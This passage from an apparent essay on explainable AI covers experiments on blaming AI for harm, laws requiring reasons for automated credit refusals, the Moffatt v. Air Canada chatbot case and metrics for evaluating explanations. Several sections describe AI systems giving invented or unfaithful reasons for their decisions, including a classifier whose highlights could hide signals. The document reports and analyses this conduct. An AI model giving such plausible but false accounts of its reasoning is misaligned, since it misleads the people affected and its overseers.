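The 2022 paper relied on earlier studies in which people blamed machines for harm, rather than on an experiment of its own. These studies included the two bail experiments in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, which used real cases from Florida, where a program called COMPAS had rated each defendant's risk from 1 to 10. The researchers treated a score of 5 or less as advice to grant bail. In one experiment, 200 participants judged an AI or human adviser, and in the other, 200 judged an AI or human decision-maker.

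Participants blamed the AI and the humans to a similar degree for the same outcomes. They gave the humans more responsibility for carrying out and overseeing the task, but expected both to justify their decisions. The experiments didn't compare AI systems that explained themselves with ones that didn't, so they don't show whether giving reasons attracts more blame.

Three members of the team, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, made that comparison a year later in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which reports three studies with 1,153 participants in total. In the first, 209 people read about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI system had rejected. The system either gave no explanation or gave one of two reasons: Taylor lacked experience, or she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the system, its developer and the hiring company deserved.

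The explanation about experience did not detectably change how much participants blamed the AI, the developer or the company. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the company but not for the AI. Participants also thought the AI had less of a duty to make sure the decision was correct, rating its duty 2.66 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 4.10 for the developer and 4.03 for the company.

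The second study used a hospital scenario in which an AI system classified a woman with symptoms of a heart attack as non-critical. The results for 406 participants were similar, although the AI received slightly more blame for a sexist explanation than for a neutral one. If the patient died, participants blamed everyone more, especially the hospital. Across all three studies, blame for the AI depended mainly on whether participants thought blaming a machine made sense.

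With about 70 people per group, the hiring study could reliably detect only a medium-sized effect, so explanations might still change blame a little. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) found a small effect opposite to the one Lima and colleagues had predicted in 2022. They asked 410 people to decide which mushrooms in 15 photographs were edible, with advice from an AI app. For half of the participants, the app also explained its advice with a heat map and similar pictures. Everyone then imagined that they had followed the app's advice and poisoned a friend. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had seen explanations rated the AI's blame at 3.72 on average, and the others rated it at 4.15.

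The effect didn't appear in a second study of 501 people, which tested three kinds of explanation separately. Average blame for the AI was 4.72 without explanations and between 4.53 and 4.62 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more, which we would not expect if the AI were shielding the developers.

The mushroom studies also come closest to testing whether explanations make the people who receive them look responsible. In both studies, participants who had seen explanations blamed themselves slightly more, but the differences could again have been due to chance. Applicants have less control than someone deciding whether to pick a mushroom, and other people may judge them more harshly than they judge themselves, so this part of the argument still needs a direct test.

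*Unveiling the hidden layer*, a 2026 experiment by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, gives the argument more support. In it, 200 people classified prices with the help of an AI, which explained its advice to some of them. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent tended to trust its competence more and shift more responsibility to it. Through these attitudes, explanations led people to abandon correct answers for wrong advice more often, though transparency also directly reduced such mistakes. The researchers controlled only who saw explanations, so they can't be sure that the shift in responsibility caused anyone's errors. They also asked about responsibility for a shared task, whereas the other studies asked about blame for harm.

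What an explanation says seems to matter more than whether one is given. A sexist reason led people to blame the developer and the company, which is roughly what supporters of explainable AI hoped explanations would do. This blame also gives a lender that discriminates a motive to hide its reasons.

However, a lender who doesn't ask for the reasons may still be held responsible. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* describes an experiment on allocating loans in which some participants on the lender's side accepted biased recommendations. Other participants fined them an average of 13.3% of their earnings. The fines were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender affected the risk scores.

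### Where blame goes when the AI can't take it

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* points out that an AI system is a convenient target for blame because it loses nothing when people blame it. In a court case, though, somebody has to pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the share of blame people assign to an AI when they learn that it can't legally bear any.

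Researchers recruited 199 people in the United States as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four stories, such as one about an AI system that deletes a business's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. They then had to divide it again without assigning any to the AI. Of the 190 jurors who passed the checks on both stories, 36% had given the AI some of the fault at least once.

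Three jurors who started with identical answers about a leaked manuscript ended up with very different ones:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, with the AI included | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The remaining juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The juror who raised the company's share of the fault to 55% gave it all of the AI's share. The one who chose 47% increased everybody's share roughly in proportion. The one who chose 30% lowered the company's share and more than doubled the victim's.

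In 73% of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user when it could have gone to the company. That figure applies if the company should take on the AI's whole share, as an employer would for an employee. It falls to 27% if it is also acceptable to increase everyone else's share in proportion, as US courts usually do when one party can't pay.

None of these stories involved an explanation, but the results matter to a refused applicant, who would be the victim here. If the lender writes "our AI system decided", some people will blame the system. When they learn that it can't be at fault, they may shift part of that blame to the applicant, which may reduce any compensation.

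In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a developer to a story lowered participants' ratings of the human user but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged. A lender might therefore look less responsible once people hear that a software company built its system, even if the lender did the same things.

### Whether chatbots leave a gap

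These studies measure whom people blame, but people can be wrong about who is to blame. The philosopher Guido Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that there may be no right person to blame for much of chatbots' output.

Philosophers have discussed responsibility gaps since 2004, when Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm that nobody could control or foresee. One of his examples is a lift that learns to reduce waiting times and strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Löhr thinks speech creates a separate responsibility gap, because statements and promises create obligations to particular people. For example, someone who promises to mow your lawn owes that to you, not to the whole neighbourhood.

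Proxy accounts, which treat a chatbot's statements as those of a person or company, work well in some of Löhr's cases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But Löhr also imagines an "Alexa 2.0" that spends a year learning its owner's habits and comes with a warning that it will make mistakes in the meantime. This assistant promises to buy a new product when it is released, but doesn't. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong with the assistant and can't say why it failed. Löhr concludes that Amazon didn't break a promise, because the company neither controlled what the assistant said nor sold a defective product.

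We could either extend our idea of responsibility to cover some chatbots, or accept that chatbots don't really state or promise anything, which would leave us with no words for what they do. Löhr prefers the first option.

Some philosophers reply that many supposed gaps are just accidents. On their view, the lift worked as intended, and people sometimes miss meetings. Löhr answers that we can't treat speech this way, because calling something a statement already implies that somebody is committed to it. But we may not have to call a chatbot's text a statement. We can call it wrong or misleading in the way a stopped clock is, which can make someone miss a train even though nobody told them the wrong time. The second option is therefore less mysterious than Löhr suggests.

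Companies can also close the gap by accepting responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could do this for autonomous weapons, and some carmakers have promised to accept liability for crashes by their self-driving cars. A lender could promise to take responsibility for anything its chatbot tells applicants about their loans. It could do so without predicting every statement, as insurers do when they cover fires they can't foresee. The promise would also create an obligation to each applicant, the kind Löhr says is missing.

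Even without a promise, the lender has less of an excuse than Amazon. The owner of Alexa 2.0 trains it, lives with it and agreed to put up with its early mistakes, but the applicant did none of this. The lender chose the chatbot, wrote its instructions, and uses it to talk about the lender's own business.

If the chatbot invents a reason about savings and the applicant asks why, the lender can apologise and give the correct reason, but it may still not know why the chatbot mentioned savings. A loan officer who made the same mistake could at least try to say what they had been thinking.

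### Sharing responsibility for a joint product

When a model, its tools and several groups of people jointly produce an explanation, responsibility often can't be divided in proportion to their contributions, because there is no meaningful way to assign each a percentage. For example, a lender's letter might mislead only because the software company's default settings were combined with the lender's choice to give a single reason.

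Under the legal rule of joint and several liability, a victim can recover full compensation from any one of the parties at fault, and that party can then try to recover part of it from the others. Suppose a misleading letter costs an applicant $10,000, a court finds the software company 60% at fault and the lender 40%, and the software company has gone bankrupt. If each party owed only its own share, the applicant would get $4,000. Under joint and several liability, the applicant could claim the full $10,000 from the lender.

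Nguyen and colleagues propose this rule for companies and people who fail to take reasonable care when they deploy or use generative AI. One worry is that jurors would find a rich company slightly at fault just so the victim gets paid. The researchers therefore told some of their mock jurors about rules under which a small change in the percentages of fault would greatly change the payment. Only 10 of 258 verdicts from these jurors crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from jurors who hadn't been told.

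Joint and several liability doesn't help when jurors shift the AI's fault to the victim, because that reduces the total compensation. The European Union's new product liability directive uses a similar rule and treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It applies only to harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so an applicant who lost only money couldn't use it.

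The joint-product view is therefore compatible with holding one party fully responsible to the applicant. The lender and the software company can divide the cost between themselves, and their contract may already settle how. If it doesn't, a record of who chose each setting would help.

Such records are also part of the remedy that Lima and colleagues proposed in 2022. They adapted a framework called reviewability, under which organisations document their decisions from the first plans for a system to any later investigation. They recommended that organisations also ask, at the planning stage, whether the system needs post-hoc explanations at all. Designers would then test any explanations on the people who will receive them, to make sure the explanations don't create a false sense of control. In such a test, the lender might have discovered that applicants took "low income" as advice to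 change jobs.

### Whom the law holds to account

Three laws entitle people to an explanation of some automated credit decisions, but they place the duty on different parties.

| Law | Who has the duty | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation | The controller, which decides why and how to process the personal data | The logic of the automated decision |
| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | The deployer of a high-risk AI system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
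| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The creditor | The specific reasons for the refusal |

The leading case on the data protection regulation began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on case C-203/22, the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. The customer must be able to understand which of their data it used and how.

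Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because an algorithm isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result. The lender could tell the loan applicant, for example, that income level 3 would have led to approval with the same three years in the job. A company that considers part of the information a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see.

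The words "actually applied" rule out giving a respectable reason that played no part in the decision, such as the customer's lack of savings. The ruling therefore makes faithfulness a legal requirement. It also puts the duty to explain on the company that calculated the score, although the phone company refused the customer. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court had held that producing a score can count as the automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. Otherwise, the customer might have a right to information only from the company that used the score, which doesn't have that information.

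Article 86 of the AI Act makes the deployer responsible for explaining decisions that have significant effects and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right to an explanation.

It is unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed some of it but didn't amend Article 86 or include it among the postponed provisions in Article 113. Read literally, Article 86 has therefore applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027.

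The amended Article 111 also supports the later date. The Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until December 2027, or later if it makes no significant design changes. For now, applicants in the EU have a stronger claim under the data protection regulation.

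In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused credit applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires creditors to give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in a circular that creditors had to meet these requirements even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify the reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB warned creditors against choosing reasons from a standard form if those reasons didn't reflect the real ones.

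The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal removed the regulator's published interpretation but didn't change the Act or Regulation B. A creditor that can't say why its model refused someone must still state the specific reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored.

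The same commentary leaves creditors some freedom in choosing reasons. They may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or of those who only just passed. Like the reference point in SHAP, the choice of average could change the main reason from income to length of employment, and either letter could be lawful. Creditors also don't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" would be enough. This gives the applicant less to act on than the information the European court recommends.

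US law also separates the cause of an error from the duty to correct it. If a notice is wrong because of a clerical or electronic error, the creditor hasn't violated the rule as long as the error was unintentional and the creditor had reasonable procedures to prevent it. The creditor must still correct the notice as soon as possible after discovering the error.

### When the explanation comes from a chatbot

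These laws apply when an organisation has a duty to explain. A Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned an explanation that Air Canada had offered voluntarily. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him that he could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. He bought tickets at the normal price and applied afterwards, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow claims after the journey. The chatbot had linked to a page on the airline's website that stated the policy correctly.

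Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on it. It also found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He received about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

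A small claims tribunal doesn't set a binding precedent, and this one didn't examine how the chatbot worked. Its reasoning still counts against Löhr's gap when a company's chatbot describes the company's own rules. The tribunal needed to find only that Air Canada should have taken more care, not that anyone there had approved the sentence. A lender whose chatbot invented a reason for refusing a loan would be in a similar position. The reasoning is less useful for Alexa 2.0, because Amazon never undertook to give customers correct information about film times.

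### Duties to explain and the act of explaining

These laws can assign the duty to explain to different parties even when the system is the same, so they don't settle who the explainer is. Suppose a lender bases its refusals on scores from an outside company. In the EU, the scoring company may have to explain how it reached the score. In the United States, the lender has to state the reasons for the refusal, even if it gets them from the scoring company. The model, the score and the letter could be identical in both places. The laws differ because legislators and courts decide who should bear the duty by considering who has the information, who deals with the applicant and who can pay.

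Having a duty to explain is also different from explaining. Dun & Bradstreet was responsible for giving an explanation, and the Austrian court found that it hadn't given one. Conversely, an applicant's friend who works at the lender might explain the refusal perfectly without having any duty to do so.

The law influences who explains. A lender that must state its reasons will usually do so in its own name, which makes it the principal in Goffman's sense. The law also requires those reasons to be the actual ones, which gives the lender a motive to find out how its model works. But the law can leave open who the letter's author is and whether anyone meets Achinstein's condition.

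The tribunal in *Moffatt* could decide the case without asking whether a chatbot can assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn, who think current chatbots can't, could accept the result. Löhr, who would rather extend our idea of responsibility to some chatbots, could accept it too. They would still disagree about who, if anyone, told Moffatt that he could apply after buying his ticket.

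## How each answer changes the evaluation of explanations

Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt false information, so its answer was bad by any standard. Most explanations are harder to judge. Suppose the lender writes to the applicant who scored 2 × 3 = 6, "We refused your loan because of short job tenure." This is partly true, because a fourth year in the job would have raised the score to 8. But people expect different things from a measuring instrument, such as a thermometer, than from a bank, so how good the explanation is depends partly on who or what gave it.

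### Four standards for one sentence

If a language model decided on the loan and wrote the sentence itself, the obvious check is whether the sentence matches what the model does. As in the tests of self-explanations, we can ask what a reader would predict from it. The reader would expect the model to approve someone with the same income and a longer time in the job, and four years would be enough. The reader would also expect the model to refuse anyone with only two years, but an applicant with income level 4 and two years in the job scores 8 and gets the loan. The sentence is right about the applicant it was written for but doesn't fit how the model treats others.

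An explanation method should be accurate and stable, like any measuring instrument. When SHAP compares the applicant with an approved one who has the same income and six years in the job, tenure's share is −6 and income's is 0 every time the calculation runs. Bordt, Raidl and Luxburg argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that explanations are statistics about complicated functions, and that researchers must think carefully about how those statistics relate to people's questions. The −6 is a correct statistic, but nobody can interpret it without knowing the comparison, which the letter omits.

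Another test of accuracy gives a different result. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes scoring an explanation by how well the inputs it ranks highest predict the model's output. We can try a simplified version on the applicant and the four close variants from the LIME example. If we predict each score from the average for applicants with the same tenure, the squared errors add up to 18, compared with 8 if we use the average for applicants with the same income. Income is the better single predictor among these applicants, so "short job tenure" fails this test even though the SHAP calculation was correct.

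The same paper holds that a metric shouldn't always score an explanation higher for staying the same when the case changes. A letter generator that gave everyone "short job tenure" as the reason would be perfectly stable but useless.

A designer or deployer can find out what applicants need, so we can fairly ask whether the letter is relevant, what it omits and whether the lender is being candid. The letter is relevant to an applicant who can stay in the same job, because waiting a year would help. But it omits that income level 3 would have been enough with the same three years, so an applicant who could have asked for a raise may wait a year unnecessarily. Nobody can tell from the sentence why the lender left income out, so nobody can judge from it whether the lender is being candid.

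If an explanation is a joint product, an evaluator can split it into separate claims and check each one against its source. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) does this with descriptions of a language model's activations. One judge checks the description against the text that produced the activations to find the share of claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support. Another judge sees only the description and uses it to answer questions, which measures how useful it is. A third judges the writing. The paper notes that the text can support a claim that doesn't describe the model's internal computation.

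The lender's sentence contains at least four claims. The application form supports the claim that the applicant has been in the job for three years, and the lender's rule supports the claim that tenure affects the score. SHAP supports the claim that tenure was the main reason, but only for one comparison. Nothing supports the claim that three years is "short", because the rule has no minimum tenure.

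| Explainer | Where the sentence passes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A fourth year would have reversed the refusal | It suggests that the model refuses everyone with two years in the job |
| The method | Tenure's share is exactly −6 in the chosen comparison | It doesn't name the comparison, and income predicts similar applicants' scores better |
| The designer or deployer | Waiting a year in the same job would help | It doesn't mention that a raise would also be enough |
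| A joint product | The form and the rule support two of the claims | No source says that three years is short |

A slightly longer sentence would avoid most of these failures: "One more year in your current job, or one more income level with the same time in the job, would have been enough." It leaves out any claim about which factor mattered more, so no comparison is needed, and it doesn't describe three years as short.

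Showing readers the source of each claim may also help them. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot made statements about a dataset. Participants who could follow a citation from each statement to the analysis behind it rated their understanding of the system at 2.40 on average, compared with 1.47 for those who saw the program code instead and 1.00 for those who got no explanation. Participants may have misjudged their own understanding.

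### Sorting metrics by speech act

In *Perlocution vs Illocution*, Sovrano and Vitali (2023) use Austin's three kinds of speech act to sort explainability metrics. They identify what each metric is for and how it works, then match it to the closest philosophical theory of explanation.

| Kind of metric | What it judges | Examples | Where Sovrano and Vitali think it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locutionary | Whether the content says something correct about the system | Fidelity, stability, number of rules | Most XAI research |
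| Illocutionary | The explanation given, by how well it answers the questions people are likely to have | Degree of Explainability | Law |
| Perlocutionary | The effect on the person who receives it | Satisfaction, trust, performance on a task | Education |

They argue that a legal explanation must contain the necessary information in language that people can easily understand, but doesn't have to suit every individual. A lender hasn't failed in its legal duty just because one applicant didn't read the letter properly, whereas a teacher who explains relativity to a three-year-old has failed if the child learns nothing. The lender can also use an illocutionary metric to judge a letter before sending it, while a perlocutionary metric can be applied only after people have read it.

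Sovrano and Vitali support the distinction with studies of a heart disease predictor and a credit approval system. Each came with a conventional explanation, an enhanced one with more information, and an interactive one that let users choose what to explore. The interactive versions were the most usable, but they scored the same as the enhanced versions on Degree of Explainability, the illocutionary metric, because interactivity helped people use the information without adding to it.

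These results show that the two kinds of metric measure different things, but not that the law needs the illocutionary kind. Degree of Explainability is the only illocutionary metric in the comparison, and Sovrano and Vitali invented it. It also does not measure whether the information is correct. A long, well-organised letter about the applicant's lack of savings could answer many questions and score highly even if the model did not use savings. European data protection law requires an account of the procedure the company actually applied, so a court would need a locutionary check as well. Sovrano and Vitali could agree, since they regard the locutionary act as a precondition of the other two.

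Conversely, an explanation with poor coverage can be lawful. In the United States, a letter that gives only "length of employment" may meet the legal requirements although it answers hardly any of an applicant's likely questions.

Perlocutionary metrics have a different weakness, because bad explanations can have effects that look good. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people were more likely to submit a language model's answer as their own if it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. Explanations also tended to make them more confident. A lender that measured only applicants' confidence in its letters might just learn which letters were most persuasive.

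Xuan and colleagues avoided this problem by including questions that the explanation couldn't answer, so blind confidence would have cost readers marks.

Automatic metrics aren't yet a good substitute for asking people. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared seven of them with people's ratings of counterfactual explanations. Only one correlated significantly with overall perceived quality across all the explanations, and its correlation of 0.307 accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six had correlations below 0.1. The metrics could still be useful, because people's ratings may themselves be a poor guide to whether an explanation is true.

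### Faithful explanations that mislead

How readers interpret an explanation also depends on what kind of explainer they think they are dealing with. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, show how this can make a faithful explanation misleading. They discuss text classifiers in which a selector highlights some of the words and a predictor then makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers usually count the highlights as faithful because the predictor sees nothing else.

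In their invented example, a film review says that a film about the history of Iran was interesting and that the reviewer was "only disappointed that it's so short". The system wrongly classifies the review as negative and highlights "disappointed". A reader would think that the system had misunderstood that word. But suppose the selector, which chooses the words to highlight, had learned that reviews mentioning Iran are usually negative and that people never give "Iran" as their reason. It could choose "negative" because of "Iran", then highlight "disappointed" because that word reliably produces the same verdict. The same review of a film about Hawaii would have been classified as positive.

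The highlight accurately shows what the predictor used, but it misleads because readers assume that the selector works like a person who underlines the important parts of a text before deciding. Jacovi and Goldberg call this social attribution, in which people read intentions into behaviour. They distinguish it from causal attribution, which identifies the steps that led to the result. An explanation has what they call aligned faithfulness if its causal account is accurate and the system behaves as people would expect from that account. Rizzo and colleagues add that only an interpretation can be aligned in this way, not the evidence behind it.

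Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether highlights could carry hidden signals. They trained a separate classifier to predict a system's decisions from the positions of the highlighted words alone. For one system, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time on film reviews, compared with 50% by chance. Nothing in the design prevents the system's predictor from relying on these positions, though Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the result doesn't prove it did.

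Their remedy changes the order of the steps. The predictor first decides from the whole text. The selector then picks some words, and the system checks that the predictor would make the same decision from those words alone. Readers can then correctly take the highlights as evidence for a decision the system had already made.

The new order doesn't guarantee that the highlighted words caused the decision. The system could still decide because of "Iran" and highlight "disappointed", if "disappointed" alone was enough for a negative verdict. So the highlight is closer to a justification than a rationale, in the terms of the ISO/IEC draft. That may be acceptable if readers know it, but an applicant who asks why the lender refused a loan usually wants to know the cause.

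Jacovi and Goldberg also reject plausibility as a measure of quality. They argue that an explainer may want an explanation to be plausible because it persuades, but the person receiving the explanation wants to understand how the system reached its decision. The difference matters most when the decision is wrong, because a plausible explanation then makes the mistake harder to find.

### Readers who expect the AI to agree with them

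*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) turns social attribution into a theory that makes numerical predictions. According to the theory, people start by assuming that an AI will decide as they would. When they see an explanation, they compare it with the one they would have given.

Suppose a picture shows a toaster, and you have to guess whether an AI labelled it "toaster" or "quill". You start with an 80% expectation of "toaster". Then you see a heat map of the areas that mattered to the AI. The theory gives each label a weight according to how closely the heat map resembles the area you would have marked for that label:

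weight = λ × e^(−λ × (1 − similarity))

Here similarity runs from 0 to 1, and λ controls how quickly the weight falls as the two maps become less alike. If λ is 4 and the similarity is 0.9 for "quill" and 0.4 for "toaster", the weight for "quill" is about 7.4 times the weight for "toaster". Multiplying each starting expectation by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 100% raises the chance of "quill" from 20% to about 65%.

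Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 pictures, of which the AI had classified 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants guessed which of two labels the AI had given each picture. Of these participants, 41 saw no explanations and 46 saw heat maps. The researchers made the maps for the comparison from areas that other participants had marked as important for each label.

Without explanations, people expected the AI to be right on 73% of the trials, although it was right on only about a third of the pictures. We would expect this if they were projecting their own answers onto it. The heat maps made their predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate for pictures the AI got wrong, and slightly less accurate for those it got right. For 33 of the 89 pictures, people's predictions were worse with the heat map than without.

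Across pictures, the theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with people's actual accuracy. Yang and colleagues hadn't planned this test in advance, though they had planned their six main tests, which all supported the theory. Some of the close fit arises because the researchers measured people's starting expectations in the group without explanations and chose λ to match the group with explanations. Even so, the full theory predicted responses to pictures left out of the fitting better than the starting expectations did alone.

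The participants looked at everyday objects they could easily recognise. Loan applicants may have much vaguer ideas of how a lender should decide. But the theory would explain why some applicants take "short job tenure" to mean that the lender distrusts people who change jobs, since that would have been their own reason.

People generally seem to expect human reasons from machines. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), between two thirds and three quarters of the explanations people expected from robots were anthropomorphic, even for the least human-looking robot. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that a language model's displayed reasoning encourages this, because phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" sound like a person thinking. On their account, people who see a machine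 as a thinker will defer to it only if they also believe that it knows better than they do.

Lack and colleagues conclude that designers should actively discourage people from asking models for reasons. Their argument doesn't fully support this conclusion, since they report no experiment comparing users who see a model's reasons with users who don't. Evidence that self-explanations usually help people predict what a model will do also weighs against it.

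### What a label changes

Researchers can test how much readers' beliefs about a text's source affect their judgment by showing people the same text under different labels. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be good because it is traditional. People had written all the comments with help from AI, but participants saw one of four labels or none.

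| Label | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Comments without a fallacy got similar ratings under every label, so the human labels mainly raised the ratings of comments with bad reasoning. People who saw those labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they checked less carefully. When three language models rated the same comments, the labels made little difference.

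In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) varied the label separately from the writing style. The 285 participants saw the same facts and recommendations written in the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner or an online forum. They preferred the planner's style to the AI's on nine of ten measures, and on eight even without labels. Correct labels added little. But when AI-style advice carried a false label, participants rated its overall quality 0.42 standard deviations higher than when it had no label.

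Labels naming a message's author don't always change how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read a policy message labeled as written by an expert AI model, labeled as written by a human policy expert, or not labeled. The experiment involved more than 1,500 Americans (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*). The messages changed their support for the policies by almost 10 percentage points, whatever the label.

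The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Matveev and Matveeva measured comprehension and trust among 183 students who read an AI-generated text about superconductors. Labeling the text "AI-generated" did not significantly affect comprehension, but it sharply reduced trust. Adding "human-edited" to the label removed the drop in trust. If a lender tested its letters by asking applicants how much they trusted them, adding "reviewed by our staff" could therefore improve the results without making the letters any clearer.

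None of these texts explained a model's decision, so the evidence about refusal letters is indirect. It still suggests that evaluators should hide the source when they want to judge the content, but hiding it won't stop people from guessing. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 readers with a background in machine learning couldn't reliably tell whether a person or a language model had written a research abstract, but their beliefs about the author affected their ratings.

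### The question that an explanation answers

A developer and a regulator can carefully read the same attribution chart and disagree about whether it explains anything. *Explanation for Whom?* starts from this situation. Common standards such as faithfulness, stability and sparsity (how few factors an explanation contains) describe how the chart relates to the model, but have little to do with the question someone wanted it to answer. The paper finds the same problem in Hempel's theory.

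The contrast the person asking has in mind is part of what is missing. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) uses a theory in which a question also comes with a standard of relevance that determines what can count as an answer. Two people can therefore ask why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it and still need different answers, because they care about different kinds of reason.

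*ExCritique* (2026), which describes a tool for evaluating AI-generated explanations, gives an example of a metric that doesn't test whether an explanation answers the question. The question was how things in a picture were related, and the metric gave the explanation full credit for identifying a cow and a sheep, which doesn't establish how the two are related. Similarly, a metric that checked whether the lender's letter mentioned a feature the model uses would give "short job tenure" full marks, even if the applicant had asked whether a raise would help.

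One solution is to write a separate explanation for each audience. *Explanation for Whom?* proposes what it calls hospitality instead, which means keeping one record in which several legitimate questions about the same decision each get their own labelled answer. The record also shows where the answers differ. For the refused loan, it might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What would have got me this loan? (applicant) | One more year in the job, or one more income level |
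| Why did my colleague with the same income get a loan? (applicant) | The colleague has been in the job longer |
| Did the lender follow its own rule? (regulator) | Yes, because 2 × 3 = 6 and the pass mark is 8 |
| Which input matters more among similar applicants? (developer) | Income |

"Short job tenure" is a complete answer to the colleague question, a partial answer to the first and the wrong answer to the last. If the answers are in separate documents, perhaps nobody would notice this, and a regulator who saw two of them could suspect the lender of changing its story. If the answers are in a single record, the applicant can also see that an answer to someone else's question isn't advice.

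Somebody still has to decide which questions are legitimate. A lender might record all four of these questions and omit "Who chose the pass mark, and why?" Hospitality makes it easier to judge an explanation against a question, but whoever controls the list of questions can still leave out inconvenient ones.

### Judging an explanation without naming an explainer

Once the question is fixed, it may seem unnecessary to know who answered it. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing who wrote it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is therefore well defined without reference to an explainer.

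This reply is right about most of what the four standards check. Anyone with the lender's rule can confirm that a fourth year would have been enough, that income predicts similar applicants' scores better, and that the letter leaves out the effect of a raise. These facts are the same whether a loan officer, a language model or a template produced the sentence. People don't have to accept that networks contain explanations, because they can compare the sentence with what the model does. The experiments with labels also give a practical reason to judge explanations anonymously.

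Who the explainer is affects whether anyone is at fault for a shortcoming in the explanation. If SHAP returns −6 for tenure and its output leaves out a raise, SHAP hasn't failed, because it is a tool for measuring, not for giving advice. A lender that leaves the raise out of its letter has less of an excuse, because it knows applicants will act on the letter. The explanation is equally incomplete in both cases, since the omission does the applicant the same harm, but only the lender had a duty to complete it.

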